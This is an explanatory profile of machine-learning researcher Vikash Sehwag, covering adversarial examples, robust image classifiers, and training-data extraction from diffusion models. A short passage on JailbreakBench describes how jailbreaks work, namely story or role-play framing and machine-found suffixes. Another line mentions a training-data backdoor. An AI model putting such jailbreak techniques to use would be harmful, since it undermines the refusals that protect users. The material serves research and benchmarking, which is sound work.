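# Vikash Sehwag: career and research from Princeton to Sony AI and Google DeepMind

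## Education, posts and collaborators

Vikash Sehwag is a machine-learning researcher who works on the security, privacy and safety of AI models. He received his PhD from Princeton University in 2023, worked at Sony AI, and has since moved to Google DeepMind. Most of his papers are on adversarial machine learning, the study of how people can deliberately make a model fail and how to build models that are harder to fool. He began with image classifiers, which label what is in a picture, then turned to image generators. Since 2024 he has also co-written papers on language models.

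The author lists of three papers from 2025 indicate that Sehwag now works at Google DeepMind. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, July 2025) and *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, November 2025) both give Google DeepMind as his affiliation. (The first author of *PropensityBench* is Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI; Vikash Sehwag is fourth of seven.) The clearest evidence is in *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, December 2025), which lists him under Sony AI with the footnote "Now at Google Deepmind". Sony AI still had a page of his publications up in January 2026, but the page gives no job title or dates, and companies often keep such pages up after someone leaves, so it is weak evidence against the three papers.

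No public source gives the date he moved to DeepMind. The Org's *Vikash Sehwag*, a profile on a website of company organisation charts, lists him at Sony AI from September 2023, so he moved between then and July 2025. The move was probably late in that period, since preprints with Sony colleagues kept appearing until March 2025. No public source describes his duties at DeepMind either. According to a footnote in the July paper, its DeepMind authors contributed "in an advisory capacity only" and DeepMind carried out none of the research.

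### Kharagpur: circuits and hardware security

According to The Org, Sehwag has a BTech in electronics and electrical communication engineering from the Indian Institute of Technology, Kharagpur, and his early papers fit that degree. The Org also lists an earlier BTech in mechanical engineering from the National Institute of Technology Kurukshetra. It is the only source for that earlier degree and for the months in this account of his career, so the months are best read as approximate.

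dblp's *Vikash Sehwag*, his entry in the main bibliography of computer science, starts in 2015 with a seven-author design for a neural-network circuit built from memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. A grid of memristors can do a neural network's basic sum, inputs times weights, with currents instead of digital arithmetic. In 2016 he and Tanujay Saha published a physical unclonable function, or PUF. No two chips leave a factory exactly alike, and a PUF turns the differences into a fingerprint: someone sends the chip a challenge, and the answer depends on tiny variations that a forger can't copy. Theirs used variations in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. Another 2016 paper, with Saurav Maji and Mrigank Sharad, took variation as a nuisance instead, and analysed what it does to the performance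 of a type of low-voltage transistor.

Two more papers from this line came out after he left for Princeton. A 2018 article described a circuit for generating the random bit streams that stochastic computing uses to represent numbers, and a 2021 article put PUFs into the communication networks inside chips. The PUF work was his first on security, and it already involved an adversary who wants to imitate a device. The hardware papers otherwise have little to do with his later research.

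### Princeton: adversarial examples

Sehwag was a research assistant at Princeton from September 2017 to May 2023, according to The Org. His PhD supervisors were Prateek Mittal, who works on security and privacy, and Mung Chiang, known for his research on communication networks. When Sehwag started, Chiang had just left Princeton to become dean of engineering at Purdue University. Chiang became Purdue's president in 2023, before Sehwag finished. The Org describes the degree as a PhD in artificial intelligence, but the library record of the thesis lists it under computer engineering. Computer engineering is more consistent with Mittal's post in Princeton's Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering.

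Sehwag's first paper with the two advisers, "Not All Pixels are Born Equal" (2018), was a short one about attacks on image classifiers in which the attacker may change only part of the picture. These attacks use adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets them wrong. The largest change an attacker may make to an input is called the perturbation budget, written ε. Usually, ε limits the change to each pixel value separately. On a scale where 0 is no light and 1 is full brightness, a common choice is ε = 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, which a person would barely notice.

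A small calculation shows why such a change can matter so much. Take a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the image is a list of 3,072 numbers, x₁ to x₃₀₇₂. A linear classifier multiplies each number by a weight and adds everything up:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂ + b

where b is a constant. It answers "cat" if the score s is above zero and "dog" if it is below. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01. The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers each value that has a negative weight by ε. One such change moves the score by 8/255 × 0.01, about 0.0003, which is nothing. But all 3,072 changes push the same way:

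ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|) = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96

By reversing every change the attacker can push the score down by the same amount, so a confident "cat" at 0.9 becomes a "dog" at −0.06. (In practice the attacker gets a bit less, because a value already at 0 or 1 has no room to move further out.)

Random noise of the same size does almost no harm. If each value goes up or down by ε with equal probability, most of the changes cancel, and the score typically moves by about ε × 0.01 × √3,072, or 0.017. The deliberate change moves it about 55 times as far. The gap widens with the size of the image, because the attacker's effect grows with the number of values and the noise's effect only with its square root. So a classifier can look very stable in ordinary testing and still have no defence against someone who knows its weights. Deep neural networks are roughly linear only over small distances,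 so the attacker works out how the score responds to each pixel, takes a small step, and repeats until the total change reaches its limit.

Much of Sehwag's work at Princeton follows from this problem. He worked on shrinking networks without losing their resistance to attack (HYDRA, 2020) and on a public ranking of defences (RobustBench, 2021). In a 2019 paper he studied attacks that start from a picture belonging to none of the classes a model knows, which is closer to what a deployed system encounters than a test set limited to known classes. In 2021 he, Chiang and Mittal published SSD, a method for detecting such inputs using only unlabelled data.

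### Internships, the thesis and the seminar series

He did two industry internships during his PhD. At Microsoft Research he worked on making neural networks withstand several kinds of attack, which led to a 2021 paper with Jack Stokes and Cha Zhang on physical changes to images. In the summer of 2021 he joined Meta's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own models to find weaknesses. There he began working on diffusion models, which have been part of his work since.

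A diffusion model is an image generator that learns by removing noise. During training, a program takes a real picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise z:

x_t = √a · x₀ + √(1 − a) · z

The picture is nearly clean when a is close to 1 and nearly all noise when a is close to 0. The network receives the mixture and the noise level and predicts z, and training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared error of that prediction. To produce a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, uses the network to estimate what part of it is noise, removes a little of that noise, and repeats, often for dozens of steps or more. A text-to-image model works the same way but also receives a caption, which steers each step. The Meta project used this method to produce convincing pictures of the kinds a generator seldom makes by itself.

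His 2023 thesis, *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative AI: An AI-Safety Centric Approach*, is 171 pages long. It probably draws on two earlier results that match the promises and pitfalls of its title. In 2022, he and his Princeton colleagues showed that synthetic images from a diffusion model help train classifiers that resist adversarial examples. He was also fifth of nine authors on a January 2023 paper showing that training images could be recovered from diffusion models.

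In 2022 he also organised an online seminar series on security and privacy in machine learning, with Cihang Xie of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Jamie Hayes of DeepMind. Mittal and Reza Shokri of the National University of Singapore advised. The series had twenty talks, held on Tuesdays between 7 June and 13 December, each with 40 minutes for the talk and 20 for discussion. Tom Goldstein of the University of Maryland gave the first, on how federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data, can still leak users' private data. Katherine Lee of Google Brain spoke in August on how language models memorise their training text. Several people involved in the series have also written papers with him, including Hayes, a co-author of the January 2023 paper about recovering training pictures, and Goldstein, the last-named author of *FineGRAIN*.

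Sehwag received two honours as a student or shortly afterwards, the Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship and the AdvML Rising Star Award. Georgia Tech's *Crafton, Chang Tapped for Qualcomm Innovation Fellowship*, about the 2019 round, describes the fellowship as an award to pairs of PhD students and their advisers, judged by Qualcomm on a written proposal, a presentation and a poster. The Rising Star Award is for young researchers in adversarial machine learning. For 2021, the AdvML workshop offered two of these awards, with funding from the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab. The 2023 workshop took place at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose schedule lists award talks by Tianlong Chen and Sehwag. Sehwag's was on privacy leakage in large generative models.

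### Sony AI and the turn to language models

At Sony AI he was a research scientist and, by his own account, led work on the safety and usefulness of large generative models. Sony AI credits him with ten papers from 2023 to 2025. Eight of them are with Lingjuan Lyu, his main collaborator there. Their joint papers study how to tell a synthetic picture from a photograph, trace a picture to the model that made it, and train an image generator cheaply. The two papers without Lyu continue Princeton work on differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit how much any one person's data can affect the model.

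Sehwag also began publishing on language models while at Sony. In 2024 he was sixth of twelve authors on JailbreakBench, a standard test for jailbreaks. Companies train language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with a crime, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply anyway. Some jailbreaks put the request inside a story or a role-play. Others add a string of odd-looking characters to the end of the request, which a program has found by trial and error.

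A jailbreak is closely related to an adversarial example but harder to define. There is usually no perturbation limit ε, since the attacker can write anything and the prompt doesn't have to look innocent. There is also no correct label to check the answer against, so a person or another model has to read the reply and decide whether it actually contains the forbidden content. Two research groups with different judges can therefore report very different success rates for the same attack.

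### Collaborators

As of May 2025, dblp listed 24 conference and workshop papers by Sehwag, 15 of them with Mittal. Chiang co-wrote five of the 24, all between 2018 and 2022, and a journal article about speeding up federated learning by choosing more carefully which devices take part in each round.

Arjun Bhagoji's work with Sehwag dates back to the 2018 paper on partial-image attacks. They later worked with Daniel Cullina and Mittal to derive lower bounds on any classifier's loss under attack. These bounds show how much of a defence's failure is unavoidable and how much could be fixed by better training. Bhagoji and Sehwag also worked with Chong Xiang on PatchGuard, a defence against adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image that an attacker can change without limit. PatchGuard bases each of the network's internal features on a small part of the image, so that a patch can corrupt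 only a few features, and then masks the suspicious ones.

Sehwag's work with Saeed Mahloujifar dealt mostly with attacks on the learning process. One paper used rotation as a backdoor, a hidden trigger that an attacker plants through the training data. Another examined models that keep adapting to their inputs after release and can therefore learn bad behavior from a malicious user's data. Edoardo Debenedetti worked with Sehwag on RobustBench and JailbreakBench, and led a 2023 paper on vision transformers, a newer type of image network. The paper found that, contrary to the usual advice, these networks learn to resist attacks better with lighter random changes to the training images.

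Sehwag has continued to work with these collaborators after changing employers. He had already published with five of his six co-authors on the July 2025 paper, namely Wu, Xiang, Jiachen Wang, Chawin Sitawarin and Mittal; only Weichen Yu was new. This and the footnote about advisory roles make the paper look much more like a Princeton project with two former colleagues at DeepMind than like DeepMind research.

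Sehwag has been first author less often since 2022. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the hands-on work, and the last is often the supervisor. He is first author on nine of the 24 papers, and all nine appeared in 2022 or earlier. From 2023 to May 2025, he is first author only on his thesis and on "Stretching Each Dollar", the Sony paper on cheap training. On the three papers that list him at DeepMind, he is fourth of six, fourth of seven and sixth of seven.

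## Making image classifiers resist attack

The main defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training. A program attacks each training picture, and the network learns from the attacked version. Aleksander Madry and colleagues gave the method its usual form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

min_θ E [ max_{δ ∈ Δ} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

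Here x is a picture, y is its correct label and θ is the network's weights. The attacker adds a change δ from the set Δ of permitted changes, usually those within the perturbation budget ε. The loss L grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part finds the most harmful change, E averages the resulting loss over the training pictures, and the outer part adjusts the weights to lower that average.

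Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the method of repeated small steps from the previous section. With ten steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times the usual computation.

Researchers report both clean accuracy for such a network, measured on unaltered pictures, and robust accuracy, the share of test pictures it still gets right under attack. Adversarial training nearly always lowers clean accuracy, and the linear cat-and-dog classifier from the previous section shows why. The worst attack on that classifier lowers the score for the right answer by exactly ε × (|w₁| + … + |w₃₀₇₂|), so each weight lets the attacker subtract ε times its size. Suppose one pixel value is on average 0.02 above mid-grey in cat pictures and 0.02 below it in dog pictures. A weight of 0.01 on that value adds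 0.0002 to the average score for the right answer, but with ε = 8/255 the attacker can take away 0.0003. A classifier trained under attack therefore does better to ignore the value. Its clean accuracy falls because thousands of faint clues like this one, added together, are very useful on unaltered pictures.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 96 robust deep networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar design on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. The robust networks were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on clean pictures.

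Adversarial training also needs more data than ordinary training. The network has to classify every slightly altered version of a picture correctly, and it can learn to do this for the training pictures but still fail on new ones.

### HYDRA: smaller networks

Robust networks tend to be large, which is a problem for devices with little memory. Engineers often shrink an ordinary network by pruning it. They train the network, delete most of its connections, and train the rest a little longer. They usually delete the connections with the smallest weights, assuming these matter least.

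Deleting the smallest weights is a rule from ordinary training, and it works badly on robust networks. On CIFAR-10, removing the 99% of connections with the smallest weights cut an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy from 57.2% to 36.1%. A small weight may have little effect on a clean image but still matter when an attacker changes thousands of pixels at once.

Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, made the choice of connections part of the robust training problem. (Sehwag was first of four authors, with Mittal and with Shiqi Wang and Suman Jana of Columbia University.) They looked for a mask m, a list with a 1 for each connection to keep and a 0 for each one to delete:

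m̂ = argmin_m E [ L_adv(θ ⊙ m, x, y) ], with at most k ones in m

L_adv is the loss under attack, and θ ⊙ m is the trained weights with the deleted ones set to zero. Gradient methods can't adjust a list of zeros and ones directly, so each connection gets an importance score that can take any value. The network predicts with only the k top-scoring connections, but every training step updates all the scores, so a deleted connection can come back.

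HYDRA's performance depended heavily on the starting scores. With random scores, it did worse than the old rule when deleting 90% of connections. It worked when the scores started in proportion to the weights. In effect, HYDRA starts by ranking connections by weight size, then corrects that ranking through training under attack.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 for a mid-sized network called WRN-28-4. The attack was PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts, at ε = 8/255. Before pruning, the network had 85.6% clean and 57.2% robust accuracy.

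| Connections deleted | By weight size: clean / robust | HYDRA: clean / robust |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.8% / 53.8% | 83.7% / 55.2% |
| 95% | 79.3% / 48.8% | 82.7% / 54.2% |
| 99% | 66.6% / 36.1% | 75.6% / 47.3% |

HYDRA's advantage over the old rule is small when 90% of connections are deleted but large at 99%. It is also smaller on harder data. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, deleting 99% of connections cut robust accuracy from 32.0% to 13.0% with HYDRA and to 9.8% with the old rule, too low for either network to be much use.

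HYDRA deletes single connections scattered through the network, which does little to speed it up on ordinary chips. Deleting whole filters, the blocks of weights that a network applies across a picture, would help more, but it does much more damage. Deleting half the filters of another CIFAR-10 network lowered its robust accuracy from 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with the old rule.

More surprisingly, Sehwag and colleagues found a network with 43.5% robust accuracy inside one that had 0%. The original network had been trained without attacks, and they deleted half its connections without changing the remaining weights.

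### RobustBench: a common test

A classifier's robust accuracy score depends on the attack used to test it. Computing the true figure is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and count the images the network still classifies correctly. The count is only an upper bound, since a better attack might cause more errors.

Many published defences failed for this reason. Some made the attack harder to carry out without making the network's answers more stable. For example, a network that rounds its inputs to a few levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. But the adversarial examples still exist, and an attacker who searches without gradients can find them. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

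*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public ranking that applies the same test to every model. Sehwag is third of the paper's eight authors and one of four marked as equal contributors. The test is AutoAttack, a fixed series of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically, one looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer, and the last, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images for which the earlier attacks failed. The main ranking uses ε = 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

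The entry rules exclude the kinds of defence that AutoAttack can't measure reliably. A network must have usable gradients, must give the same answer each time it sees the same input, and must not run its own optimisation while answering. Entrants must also have a public paper and share their trained weights, so that the organisers can run the test themselves. These rules may exclude a good defence, such as one that uses randomness well. Croce and colleagues accepted that risk because they had no standard test for such defences, and said they would relax the rules if one appeared.

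A fixed test can overestimate the robustness of even a permitted network. AutoAttack lowered one defence's published robust accuracy from 52.4% to 18.5%, but most of the later drop came from Square Attack, which uses the least information about the network and should normally add little. When the team ran Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one, the score fell to 7.4%. They then added a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers a score by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. They also invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, each designed for a particular defence, and the ranking shows the lowest score from any attack beside the AutoAttack score.

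The warning detects only one symptom, though. A defence designed around AutoAttack could in principle avoid triggering it, and the ranking would then depend on someone writing an adaptive attack. The test also covers only small changes of a fixed kind, and Croce and colleagues wrote that a good score doesn't guarantee safety in real use. They also found side effects that the ranking leaves out. Robust models were worse than ordinary ones at detecting images from outside their classes, and most were far less confident than their accuracy justified.

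RobustBench nevertheless became a standard reference, and five of its authors later worked on JailbreakBench. The best CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench in 2021 had a robust accuracy of 66.6%.

### Training on generated pictures

The leading entries in 2021 used extra training images, but real images are costly to collect. In *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021), Sehwag, Mahloujifar and colleagues asked whether an image generator could supply the extra images. Sehwag was the first of seven authors, and Mung Chiang and Mittal were the last two.

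The worry is that a network might become robust on generated pictures and stay fragile on real ones. Let Rob(h, D) be the average distance from a picture in the collection D to the nearest picture that the classifier h gets wrong. Write D for the real pictures and D̃ for the generated ones, with the same mix of classes in both. Then for any classifier:

|Rob(h, D̃) − Rob(h, D)| ≤ cwd(D, D̃)

The right-hand side is the conditional Wasserstein distance. This is the smallest average distance that can be achieved by pairing each real image with a generated image of the same class, such as a real cat with a generated cat.

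If a real cat picture and its generated partner are a distance d apart, and the nearest error is at distance r from the generated picture, then that error is at most r + d from the real one. The same holds in the other direction, so the two pictures' distances to their nearest errors differ by at most d. Averaging over all the pairs gives the bound. However, the bound applies to average distance, while robust accuracy is the share of pictures whose nearest error is more than ε away. Two classifiers can therefore have the same average distance but quite different robust accuracy.

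Nobody can easily compute the conditional Wasserstein distance from samples, so the team needed a substitute for comparing generators. They trained a second network to tell real pictures from generated ones. Without an attack this was no help, because even a small network got nearly 100% for every generator. So they let an attacker change each picture by up to ε and trained the second network to cope. As ε grows, its accuracy falls towards 50%, which is guessing, and it falls sooner when the two collections are close together. Their measure, ARC, is the area between the accuracy curve and the 50% line:

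ARC = ∫ (accuracy at ε − ½) dε

They also proved that cwd ≥ 4 × ARC, so a large ARC means that a generator's pictures are far from the real ones. The pictures may still be far from the real ones when ARC is small.

The evidence for ARC is therefore experimental. The team took a million pictures from each of seven generators, trained a classifier on each set alone, and tested it on real CIFAR-10 pictures. ARC exactly predicted the order of the generators by their classifiers' robust accuracy. FID, the usual measure of image quality, was wrong by 1.7 places on average and ranked StyleGAN first. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN), which is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't tell from real ones. DDPM, a diffusion model, did best. A classifier trained only on its pictures reached 53.1% robust accuracy, compared with 48.7% for one trained on the 50,000 real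 pictures. Seven generators on one dataset is a small sample, but the gap between DDPM and StyleGAN, which reached 45.0%, is too large to attribute to chance.

For the main results, Sehwag and his coauthors trained on both real and generated images, weighting the loss 0.4 for real and 0.6 for generated. They measured robust accuracy against AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. With a larger network on CIFAR-10, adding generated images raised robust accuracy from 53.1% to 60.6% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 87.0%. An earlier method that added real images had reached 59.5% robust accuracy, so the generated ones were at least as good. Using StyleGAN images instead lowered robust accuracy slightly, to 52.5%.

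The gain is surprising because DDPM was trained on the same 50,000 pictures. Presumably it generates plausible variations between them, since repeating memorised pictures would add nothing. The benefit depended heavily on the dataset. Robust accuracy rose from 27.8% to 31.2% on CIFAR-100, but only from 28.1% to 28.4% on a reduced-size ImageNet at ε = 2/255.

Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and colleagues independently found a similar benefit at about the same time, which makes the CIFAR-10 result more credible. It has since become normal to train the strongest robust classifiers partly on generated images.

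### Changes that are not small

All these results assume an attacker who makes tiny changes to pixels, but someone attacking a camera might instead tilt a sign or wait for fog. *Beyond Lp Norms* (Sehwag, Stokes and Zhang, 2021), the paper from Sehwag's Microsoft internship, tested 24 such changes on ImageNet, including rotation, blur, snow and cloud. Gradients were little help to the attacker because the loss rises and falls irregularly as a picture turns or darkens. But a rotation has only one setting, its angle, so the attack tried 50 random values and kept the one that was worst for the classifier.

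An ordinary network's robust accuracy, averaged over the 24 attacks, was 21.4%. The defence, which required little computation, applied one randomly chosen change to each picture at each training step. It raised the average to 50.0% and clean accuracy from 68.4% to 71.8%. The comparison favours the defence because the ordinary network had trained with no random changes at all, which is unusual. The average also overstates robustness against an attacker who can pick the most effective of the 24 attacks for each picture. The training did not protect against pixel attacks. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, robust accuracy at ε = 2/255 was 0% until the team added pixel attacks to the training.

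A company can't train its model against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It can update the model when a new attack appears, but the model may then become less resistant to earlier ones. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem. It lists Sehwag as the fourth of five authors, with Google DeepMind as his affiliation. The preprint dates from February 2025, so he had probably moved there by then, some months before the July paper.

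They began with a CIFAR-10 network that had 69.7% robust accuracy against a pixel attack with a limit on the total change. Further training against StAdv, an attack that slightly bends the picture, cut this to 45.5%. Their remedy adds a penalty to the loss:

λ × average of max ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the network's list of raw class scores for a picture, x′ is an attacked version of the picture, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty applies whenever an attack changes the scores, even if the predicted class stays the same. With the penalty in both stages of training, accuracy against the original attack fell only from 69.8% to 62.2%.

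After training on four attacks in sequence, the network classified 34.9% of test pictures correctly under all four, compared with 29.4% without the penalty. Training a new network on all four attacks at once did slightly better, at 37.4%, but took 61 hours of computation, compared with 27 for the whole sequence and a little over three for its last update. The method is therefore most useful when a fix is urgent. On CIFAR-100 and the ten-class ImageNet subset, training a new network gave better results, and Dai and colleagues left open which approach is best in general.

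### Computing power and the current record

Much of the progress on RobustBench came from larger networks and longer training, so it is natural to ask how far more computing power can go. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with different sizes, attack strengths and amounts of data. Sehwag was fourth of six authors. They fitted a curve to the best result at each level of computation:

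robust accuracy = C × (computation)^α

The exponent α was 0.01, so a hundred times more computation would multiply robust accuracy by 100^0.01, or about 1.05, for example from 60% to just under 63%. Networks trained with generated images improved faster.

This study has a serious weakness, which the team reported themselves. They couldn't reproduce one of the best published recipes, getting 59.9% instead of the 63.6% in the original paper. They took this as a sign that such methods are brittle, but it could equally mean that their curve understates what good training achieves.

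*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) gave a partial answer. It used scaling laws to choose the network size and the amount of data together, and found that the previous record-holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its training. A network with 79 million weights beat it by about a point. The largest run, on 500 million samples with seven generated pictures for every real one, reached 73.7%. Better training choices could therefore improve on the 2023 curve, but the record had already been about 71% in 2023, so even this very large run added fewer than three points.

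The best CIFAR-10 score that Bunzel found on RobustBench in July 2026 was 75.3%, with 93.6% clean accuracy, from a network called MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16. The network still misclassifies about one test picture in four after changes that a person would barely notice, while the best ordinary classifiers are right 99.5% of the time on unaltered pictures. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) describes progress on the benchmark as having plateaued, and none of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison for this ranking dates from after 2024. One likely reason is the difficulty of the problem, and another may be that many researchers in the field, including Sehwag, have turned to generators and language models.

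Work on classifiers continues, and some of it aims to reduce the computation that adversarial training needs. Fast methods typically use one attack step instead of ten, but a network trained this way can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) presents a safeguard that prevented this collapse in all four CIFAR-10 runs, while the same method without it failed about half the time. The network, a small model called ResNet-18, reached 50.5% accuracy against AutoAttack. In 2021, the same type of network reached 55.7% with slower training and images generated by a diffusion model.

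## Image generators: memorisation, training cost and detection

In his work on classifiers, Sehwag used diffusion models only to generate extra training images. During his 2021 internship at Meta, he began studying the models themselves, particularly the images they rarely produce. A dataset such as ImageNet has many ordinary views of each kind of object and few unusual ones, and a diffusion model trained on it reproduces that imbalance. Someone who wants unusual images, perhaps to test a classifier on hard cases, has to generate a large number of images and discard most of them.

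### Steering towards rare pictures

Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, steered the generator towards rare pictures while it was still removing noise. (Sehwag was first of five authors.) They first needed a number for how unusual a picture is. A trained classifier turns a picture x into a list of features f(x), and for each class y the team computed the average of those features, μ_y, and their spread, Σ_y. Apart from a constant for each class, their hardness score is

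H(x, y) = ½ (f(x) − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_y)

A picture near the average of its class gets a low score. The score rises as the picture moves away, and rises fastest in directions where the class normally varies little. At each denoising step the program then adds two small pushes:

new picture = usual step + v × (α g₁ + β g₂)

Here v is the noise variance that the model assigns to the step, and g₁ points towards pictures less typical of their class. A garbled picture is also atypical, so a large α on its own produced poor images. The other push, g₂, corrects for this by pointing towards pictures that a second network classifies as real. The team trained that network to tell real pictures from generated ones. They settled on 0.5 for both α and β.

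Steering saves more time when the wanted pictures are rare. Generating 5,000 pictures in the hardest range tested took a single A100 chip 2.8 days with steering and 16.8 days without. In the easiest range, the times were 1.9 and 2.0 days.

Training data contains few rare pictures, so a model might have memorised them. To check, the team generated 50,000 ImageNet pictures and measured how far each was, in feature space, from the nearest of the 1.2 million training pictures. The average was 0.42, against 0.29 for real pictures not used in training. This is weak evidence, because the method picks pictures that are far from the others, and a few copies would barely change the average. The team also looked at the 500 closest of the 60 billion pairs by eye and found variations but no copies, which is more persuasive. They warned that models trained on less carefully selected pictures might still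 memorise some, and that steering could then make them reproduce those pictures.

### Copies of training pictures

Ten months later, *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) reported copies of training images in the output of Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model whose weights anyone can download. Sehwag, the fifth of nine authors, was one of four who had independently proposed the question, and he tested ready-made GANs for copying.

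Exact matching is no use for pictures, since a copy can differ slightly in every pixel. The team therefore measured the distance between two pictures a and b, each a list of d values between 0 and 1:

distance(a, b) = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

"Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models" defines a training picture as extracted if someone who did not already have it could get the model to produce a version within a distance of 0.15 from the original. Saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02 on the same scale. The definition of memorisation also includes k, the number of training pictures that nearly match the copied one. A copy with a small k is more worrying because the model has stored a picture that was rare in its training data.

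This definition is narrow. Stable Diffusion can draw a recognisable Barack Obama, but the example in the paper did not meet the definition because it was more than 0.3 from every training picture.

Stable Diffusion was trained on 160 million pictures. Carlini and colleagues focused on the 350,000 with the most near-duplicates and generated 500 pictures from the caption of each, or 175 million in all. They found 94 copies within the limit, and 13 more by checking the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye. The paper gives the total as 109, though 94 and 13 make 107. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training set, partly because the team had selected pictures with many near-duplicates.

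Google's Imagen, a larger model that was not public, did worse than Stable Diffusion. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures in its training set and 3 of the 500 most unusual ones, each of which appeared there only once. The same test on Stable Diffusion found no copies among 10,000 unusual pictures.

For controlled experiments, the team trained 16 small diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and generated about a million pictures. A fixed distance limit failed to identify copies because pictures of plain blue sky are all close to one another. So the team counted a generated picture as a copy only if it was much closer to one training picture than to its 50 nearest neighbours in the training set. By this test, the models had copied 1,280 different pictures, about 2.5% of the dataset. Removing 5,275 near-duplicates and retraining lowered the number to 986, so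 duplication explains only part of the copying.

The team also generated a million pictures from each of seven published CIFAR-10 models. A lower FID means better pictures.

| Model | Type | Training pictures copied | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
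| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

OpenAI's diffusion model copied twice as many training pictures as the best GAN, though the two produced images of the same quality. This may be because a diffusion model is trained to restore the training pictures themselves, while a GAN's generator never sees them and learns only from the second network's feedback. Carlini and colleagues also concluded that better generators memorise more, but the table only weakly supports this, since DiffBigGAN makes much better pictures than E2GAN and copied fewer.

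Some pictures seem easy for any model to memorise. A StyleGAN that the team trained copied 361 pictures, and 244 of those were among the 1,280 that the diffusion models had copied, compared with about ten expected by chance.

### How much a small share matters

The 94 copies amount to one for every 3,700 captions tried, and those were the captions most likely to produce copies. That is about one copy for every 1.7 million pictures in the training set, so an ordinary user will rarely see one. The CIFAR-10 rate is far higher, but that test relied on a known, searchable training set and on several models trained on different parts of it, as *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out, and outsiders seldom have either.

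A low average does not help a person whose picture is copied, though, and 58% of the copies from Stable Diffusion were photographs of a recognisable person. Those photographs were already online. The risk is greater for private collections such as medical scans, and researchers had proposed using diffusion models to make synthetic scans in order to protect patients. Imagen's three unique pictures are the most relevant evidence for hospitals, because removing duplicates is not enough if a model also stores pictures that appear only once in its training data.

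A model can also leak private information without copying its training pictures. A membership test checks whether a model trained on a picture the tester already has, which could reveal that a patient was in a hospital's records. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues correctly identified 71% of training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A refined version identified 44% while wrongly flagging 0.1%. These tests needed full access to the model and a set of comparison models, so they show what a well-equipped attacker could do. As a model's pictures improved during training, the share of training pictures identified at a 1% false-alarm rate rose from 7% to nearly 100%.

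Later work suggests that the problem continued beyond the models of 2022. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, found largely intact training images in output from Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney v4, and reported that such copies persist even in systems whose developers remove duplicates. *Responsible Diffusion* (2025), a survey, describes a method that recovers training images from models that take no caption, a type researchers had thought safer. Differential privacy is the standard defence with a mathematical guarantee, but when Carlini and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, training failed every time.

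A single copy may be enough to infringe copyright. About 35% of the pictures extracted from Stable Diffusion carried an explicit notice restricting their use, and another 61% had no notice but may still have been protected. The paper left open whether a model that can reproduce a picture "contains" it.

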